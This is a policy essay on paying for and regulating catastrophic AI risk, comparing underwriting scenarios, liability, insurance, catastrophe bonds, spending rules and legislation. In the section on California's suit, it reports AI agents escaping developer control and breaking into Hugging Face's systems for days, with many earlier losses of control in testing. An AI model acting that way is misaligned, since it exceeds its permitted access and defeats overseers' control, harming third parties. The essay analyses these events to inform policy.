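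For its terrorism insurance programme, the US Treasury has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the time, 100 pounds of TNT, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction, so an insurer can look up which of its policies cover buildings and workers in the path of the dust.

Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, in repeated rounds:

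1. An agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of experienced underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real incidents and update their estimates of those too.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events into one figure for the risk.
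5. It publishes the story and the new figure.
6. It writes another story and starts again.

In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and spreads it through New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 people. If all of them died, the loss at $10 million a life would be $50 billion. Suppose underwriters put the chance of this at 1 in 500 a year. Suppose they also put the yearly chance of a long blackout costing $100 billion at 1 in 200, and of an engineered pandemic costing $5 trillion at 1 in 10,000. The expected losses are $100 million, $500 million and $500 million a year, or $1.1 billion in total. An analyst who used only past records of AI-assisted attacks would have estimated all three losses at zero.

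The writers and the underwriters work separately so that a story isn't judged more probable because it is frightening. An underwriter can read about the end of the world and decide that it is almost impossible. This addresses the worry about imagined losses, but it fails if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. Carpenter and colleagues show that one badly inflated estimate is most likely to trigger an unjustified ban in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance it. They also warn against giving an imagined event an infinite cost.

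The probability estimate is the weakest part of the procedure. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers mainly estimate how much they would lose, which they can work out from their policies, and not how likely the bomb is. Underwriters who estimate the odds of an AI-assisted attack have no claims to check their estimates against. The model assumes that their mistakes about losses average out to zero, but people with similar training may all be wrong in the same direction. Carpenter and colleagues have not yet tried the full procedure on AI, and they say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to run it.

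Publishing the stories is risky because attackers can read them, and an AI system with bad intentions might choose a method that nobody had described. Some stories may therefore have to stay secret, which would make the estimates harder for outsiders to check.

The stories may be most useful for working out what a defence would achieve. In the subway example, the attacker has to get an answer from the AI model, find a laboratory and reach the trains unnoticed. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that monitoring the model for requests like the attacker's could prompt searches of laboratories and warnings to passengers. Underwriters could then estimate the risk with and without the monitoring. If monitoring cut the chance of this attack from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000, it would be worth up to $50 million a year for that attack alone.

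## What could make companies or governments pay for rare catastrophes?

Lawmakers could make AI developers liable for more of the harm they cause, require them to buy insurance or cover one another's losses, set minimum standards, or spend public money. The most useful legal remedies would cost a developer money before a catastrophe, because afterwards it may not have enough left to pay for the damage. But rules for developers won't provide money for vaccines or hospitals, which mostly has to come from governments, and American voters have tended to reward politicians for disaster relief rather than preparation.

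In the earlier example, a company with $20 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion catastrophe. A $10 million safeguard would cut that chance by a tenth, which would save society an average of $50 million a year but the company only $2 million. A remedy works if it leads somebody to buy the safeguard.

### Strict liability and penalties for near misses

In most American lawsuits over accidents, a company pays only if it was negligent, meaning it took less care than it reasonably should have. Trout notes that courts usually compare the company's conduct with the best practices of its industry. If every developer tests too little, one that tests as little as the others may owe nothing. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. US law already applies this rule to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with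 explosives.

Strict liability removes a company's hope of winning in court. Under the earlier spending formula, a company with a 50% chance of escaping responsibility would spend nothing on preventing the catastrophe, while one that was sure to lose would spend $4.1 million a year. The best amount for society would be $60.7 million. Strict liability can't raise spending to that level because the company still has only $20 billion to lose.

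Some people also worry that strict liability would keep useful models off the market, since a developer would pay for all the harm its models do but earn only part of the benefit. Lawmakers could address this worry by applying strict liability only to catastrophic harm. They would also have to make clear that a developer is liable even when a criminal used its model. Otherwise the developer could argue that the criminal alone caused the harm.

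A catastrophe could cause more harm than the company responsible could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued for punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss, when a smaller incident shows that a developer was risking a much larger one. The developer would then be penalized while it could still pay.

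Suppose the company's model helps someone grow a dangerous pathogen, which infects two people before doctors contain it. A court decides that the incident had a 1-in-50 chance of becoming the $500 billion catastrophe. The company could have paid $20 billion of that, so the court awards a fiftieth of the other $480 billion, or $9.6 billion. If the company can expect one such incident every 20 years, these penalties cost it an average of $480 million a year. Adding the $20 million a year it already stood to lose gives $500 million, the full expected harm to society. If the safeguard also makes near misses a tenth rarer, it now saves the company $50 million a year, so the company buys it.

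The main objection is that nobody knows whether the chance was 1 in 50. At 1 in 500 the penalty would be $960 million, and at 1 in 5 it would be $96 billion, which would bankrupt the company. Weil's supporters can reply that even a rough penalty is closer to the real cost than no penalty, which is what the law usually imposes now for a disaster that didn't happen. That is a good argument for some penalty, but a company that expects inconsistent awards may spend more on lawyers than on safeguards.

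American courts also limit punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court wrote that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the two infected people received $10 million between them, punitive damages might be limited to about $90 million, a hundredth of the amount needed in the example. Legislators could set the penalty themselves, because courts generally review statutory penalties more leniently.

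Large penalties might also conflict with efforts to insure developers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out that limiting punitive damages would make a developer's liability easier to insure, and that scholars disagree about whether large penalties or limits on them would do the public more good.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in shows how a legal response to a smaller incident might work. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, four months after the attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI has admitted to the state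 that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The title page of the state's complaint against OpenAI cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not its AI law. A public nuisance is something that endangers a whole community, and a court can order whoever created it to remove the danger, which could be expensive. In 2019, after a long nuisance case over lead paint, three manufacturers agreed to pay ten California cities and counties $305 million. The state argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from a developer's experiments, which is essentially an argument about an externality.

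The fines are harder to predict. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, and courts have some discretion over what counts as one. The maximum would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents were a violation, but $2.5 billion if OpenAI misled a million Californians about its safeguards and each counted separately. Neither amount depends on how close the attack came to a catastrophe, so these fines differ from the penalty Weil proposes. A court order to change how OpenAI tests models may matter more to the company than the fine.

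Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that OpenAI's spokesperson complained that the suit targets one company for a problem all the leading developers have found. If other developers have the same problem, that is a good reason for a rule covering all of them, but a weak defence for a company whose agents broke into someone else's computers. Still, a lawsuit depends on somebody noticing an incident, so it may punish a developer with one visible failure and miss a more careless one that has been lucky.

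Suing over near misses can also discourage companies from looking for them. OpenAI's admission about the 80 incidents is now part of the case against it, and developers that expect their own findings to be used against them may investigate less thoroughly or keep fewer records. The state already accuses OpenAI of withholding details from its investigation. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring developers to report near misses and fining them much more for those they hide than for those they report. Outsiders will also find some incidents, as Hugging Face did.

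Nobody can yet tell whether the suit will change what OpenAI spends. The company tightened its testing in August and paused training in September, before the state sued, but the attorney general's office had announced its investigation by then. A public interest group has also sued OpenAI over the same attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Both suits are about agents that OpenAI failed to control. A similar case about misuse would need a different kind of near miss, such as a failed plot in which a chatbot gave the plotters real help.

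### Compulsory insurance from an insurer the developers own

Ordinary insurers tend to exclude the catastrophes that matter most. To close this gap, Trout proposes making a few frontier developers buy cover for specific catastrophes, with a limit of at least about $2 billion each. The policies could not exclude biological, chemical or nuclear harm or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), and the insurer would need a high financial-strength rating.

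Trout contrasts this with a weaker law that would require many AI businesses to buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm. He expects insurers to compete for that business, wait for claims before working out the right price, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would insure themselves through insurers they own. The weaker law would do little about rare and severe risks, though it would look more ambitious because it would cover more companies.

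Insurers may not sell enough cover for his stronger version. Based on conversations with them, Trout believes a few might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million.

He proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If five developers each put in $400 million, the mutual could pay one $2 billion claim. It would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. It would also have good reason to fund safety research they could all use. If the developers refused to set one up, the government would threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

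But the $2 billion limit is small. In the running example, the safeguard would save the mutual only $200,000 a year in expected claims, because the mutual covers only 0.4% of the harm. Trout thinks that raising cover beyond a certain limit doesn't lead insurers and developers to do much more about safety. Besides offering a discount, a compulsory insurer can refuse to cover a developer without the safeguard, which is a stronger tool because the developer can't legally operate without cover. But a mutual that looked only at its claims would have little reason to insist on the safeguard. Its members would have to care about their shared reputation, or the government would have to set the conditions.

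Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Trout replies that a government agency would have the same trouble, but he acknowledges that a successful private insurer could leave the government with too little expertise of its own. This doesn't have to happen, because insurers sometimes test a safety measure and then lobby for a law requiring it, as they did with airbags.

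### Making developers cover one another's losses

Friedman would go further and introduce shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the rest of the industry would pay the remainder. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. American states already use a similar system to protect policyholders when an insurer fails.

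Suppose the $20 billion company has four rivals that are equally risky and can each pay $120 billion. If the company caused the $500 billion catastrophe, it would lose its $20 billion and each rival would pay a quarter of the remaining $480 billion. Each rival's expected loss from the company's model would be $120 million a year. The $10 million safeguard would cut that by $12 million a year, so any one rival would gain by paying for it alone. The rivals could also refuse to work with the company until it improved.

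The company might take less care if its rivals have to pay for the damage it causes, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman proposes that the rivals pay only after the company has lost everything, which leaves its own incentive the same as before. If there is a reason to keep the company in business, such as a major safety breakthrough it is about to make, he suggests treating the rivals' payments as a loan and cutting off the company's access to government grants.

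Shared liability may not be enough to make companies police one another, since nuclear operators were slow to do so before Three Mile Island. It also works only if a court finds the first developer liable, and five developers could not cover the cost of a $5 trillion pandemic. A foreign developer might never pay its share.

Antitrust law, which stops competitors from making deals that harm their customers, complicates any plan that depends on developers working together. Friedman thinks courts would probably allow genuine agreements on safety, because they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. He suggests writing an explicit exemption into the law to remove any doubt.

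Safety agreements between AI companies could be challenged in court. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. An agreement to share tests or audit one another should be easier to defend than an agreement to delay new models, because a delay would limit what customers can buy. A broad antitrust exemption would also be risky, because large developers could use safety as an excuse to shut out smaller ones.

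### Selling the risk to investors

Investors in the world's capital markets have far more money than insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers sell catastrophe bonds to these investors. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them interest each year. If a catastrophe defined in the bond's terms happened, some or all of the money would pay for the damage, and the investors would lose it.

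Independent assessors would compile an index of developers' safety records, and developers with better scores would pay less interest. If a good score halved a $10 million yearly payment, the developer would save $5 million a year, half the cost of the safeguard in the example.

The hardest part is deciding when the bond pays out. The proposal describes three kinds of trigger, and the last column gives my assessment of how well each would work for a mass-casualty attack.

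| Trigger | Advantage | Problem after an AI-assisted attack |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Pays only when a developer is responsible | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to too many resources | Pays quickly | An attacker who only asked the model for advice might not set it off |
| AI-related losses across the industry pass a set total | Nobody has to blame one company | Careless developers share the cost with careful ones |

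A bond could set money aside as soon as a measurable event occurred and release it after a court confirmed who was liable. Even measurable triggers can be slow. The World Bank sold pandemic bonds in 2017 whose conditions included a 12-week wait after an outbreak began, and they paid about $196 million for Covid-19 only in spring 2020.

The bonds would also be small. AI Frontiers assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and want another 8% to 12% for taking an unfamiliar risk. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests that cover could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion, which is still at most 1% of the $500 billion catastrophe.

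Investors may demand a higher return than the authors assume, because an AI disaster would probably make technology shares fall at the same time. The authors suggest that some investors could offset those losses by betting against the shares. They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, it would be a sign that AI was riskier than developers or regulators had assumed. But it might only show that investors don't understand the bonds. Trout and colleagues add that developers know far more about the risks than the buyers do, and that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. They see the bonds as one layer of protection alongside a mutual insurer, special liability rules and a government backstop.

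### A minimum level of spending

A legal minimum for security spending addresses a different problem, which is that careless companies can make everyone else less safe. In the ransomware simulation by Hastings and Sethumadhavan, requiring companies to spend 2% of their resources on security worked better than letting each one choose, even though each simulated company always chose the option with the best expected result for itself. The requirement helped because it made the other companies spend more too.

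| Rule | What happened to the companies |
|---|---|
| No rule | They lost everything, mostly to ransoms and recovery costs |
| Spend at least 1% a year | They still lost everything, but mostly by spending it on security |
| Spend at least 2% a year | They kept a sizeable part of their wealth, and attacks stopped |
| Buy insurance | They lost everything, and insurers ended about 10% richer |

The 2% rule worked better than the 1% rule because it stopped the gangs early. Under the 1% rule, the gangs survived by robbing small, poorly defended companies and eventually wore down the strong ones. Under the 2% rule, the average company could stop more than 70% of attacks within about ten rounds, before the gangs had become rich enough to keep going. Total security spending was lower under the 2% rule because the attacks ended. Minimums above 2% also stopped the attacks but wasted money. Insurance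 did little, even when insurers made no profit, because buying it didn't make companies harder to attack.

The result depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. When the companies' wealth grew by 1% or more each round, growth outpaced the ransoms and the companies stopped investing in security. The model also leaves out failures that spread from one company to another. Its gangs stop when they run out of money, but someone who wants to start a pandemic doesn't need to make a profit.

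The best lesson for AI is therefore that a minimum can fail if it is too low, not that developers should spend 2%. A spending rule is also easy to satisfy on paper, because a developer can relabel ordinary product testing as safety work. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to its team working on control of superhuman AI, but *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received it. Lawmakers could instead require a result, such as blocking a set share of dangerous requests in an independent test, and let each developer find the cheapest way to achieve it.

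### Laws and bills for frontier AI

Current laws mostly require developers to do certain kinds of safety work rather than spend a set amount on it. In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared several stronger proposals in Congress. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Law or proposal | Status | What developers would have to pay for |
|---|---|---|
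| EU AI Act | In force | Testing the most capable models, reducing serious risks, protecting models from theft and reporting incidents |
| California SB 53 | In force | Writing and following a plan for catastrophic risk, and reporting incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | Safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Evaluations under a new federal regulator that could block dangerous models |
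| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Winning approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company, and damages for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

A company's incentive to meet these duties depends partly on the penalties. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is less than the $10 million cost of the safeguard. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue, which is up to $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A company that considered only fines would take the European law far more seriously, although a published violation in California could also lose it customers or lead to lawsuits.

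The federal proposals would give developers stronger reasons to spend. If a regulator can block a model that would earn $300 million a month, a developer will pay $10 million for a safeguard that gets it approved two weeks sooner. This works whatever the company's assets are, because the company would lose sales now rather than face a claim later that it can't pay. But approval before release does less to prevent harm from models still in development, as the Hugging Face attack showed. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could help with that. The act's liability rule concerns a model's unintended actions, so it may not cover a terrorist who gets help from a model that is working normally.

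Friedman calls the usual objection to direct regulation a "pacing problem", meaning that AI changes faster than governments can write rules. For example, a rule that applies only to models above a certain size would miss a small model that turned out to be just as dangerous. Regulators also know less than the companies they regulate. Evaluators inside the companies would narrow that gap, and the law could let a regulator update the thresholds without a new vote. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time when developers release several new models a year.

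### Subsidies, purchase promises and voters

Governments can also pay for safety directly. A subsidy of just over $8 million a year would persuade the company in the example to buy the $10 million safeguard, since the safeguard would save it $2 million. Society would gain $50 million a year. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal and Arbel, 2024) proposes using the tax system to encourage developers to build safer models. The main objection is that developers would claim money for work they would have done anyway. Auditors could check the claims, or the government could pay only for tools that rivals are free to use, because developers have less reason to build those on their own.

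Defences such as vaccines may have no buyers. An advance purchase promise guarantees sales if a company develops one successfully. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major killer of children in poor countries. Manufacturers later supplied the vaccines to dozens of those countries.

Suppose a vaccine that works against a wide range of engineered viruses would cost $300 million to develop and has a 1-in-3 chance of success. A company needs at least $900 million from a successful vaccine to break even on average, so the government promises $1.2 billion on delivery. The government's expected cost is $400 million, because it pays nothing if the vaccine fails. If a $5 trillion pandemic has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year and the vaccine would halve the harm, a successful vaccine would prevent an expected $250 million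 of harm a year. Over 20 years that comes to $5 billion, more than four times the price.

However, companies may not believe a government's promise to pay. The United States cancelled an $877.5 million anthrax vaccine contract in 2006 after the manufacturer, VaxGen, missed a deadline, and began winding down its mRNA projects in 2025. A government can make its promise more credible by setting the money aside at the start, as Congress did in 2004 with $5.6 billion for defences against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. It can also sign contracts that are expensive to cancel.

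Politicians may have little reason to pay for preparation against rare catastrophes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparation reduced future damage by about $15. A president who moved money from relief to preparation could therefore prevent a great deal of damage and lose votes.

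The study covers floods and storms, which happen often enough for voters to see both kinds of spending at work. Voters would probably notice preparation for an AI-assisted pandemic even less, since the pandemic might never happen. Their indifference makes this spending harder to win, but governments still do some of it. Britain, for example, spends £1.5 billion a year on biological security.

It also gives politicians a reason to prefer remedies that don't appear in the budget. A law that makes developers buy insurance or test their models costs taxpayers very little, and a promise of future purchases leaves most of the bill to a later government. Vaccine stockpiles and spare hospital beds are the most exposed to this problem because they need money every year.

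### Which remedy closes which gap?

The table compares the remedies on the assumption that lawmakers design them well and enforce them. The entries are judgements.

| Remedy | Harm larger than the developer can pay for | Careful developers losing ground to careless ones | Poor knowledge of the odds | Too little money for vaccines and hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | No | Partly | No | No |
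| Penalties for near misses | Yes, if courts can set them | Partly | Partly, as each case produces an estimate | No |
| Compulsory insurance | Partly, up to the policy limit | Yes | Partly, as the insurer has to study the risk | No |
| Shared residual liability | Mostly, up to what the industry can pay | Partly | Partly | No |
| Catastrophe bonds | Very little | Only if compulsory | Partly, through their price | No |
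| Minimum spending | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Direct regulation | Yes | Yes, where the law applies | Partly, through testing | No |
| Public money | Yes | No | Partly, through research | Yes, if voters allow it |
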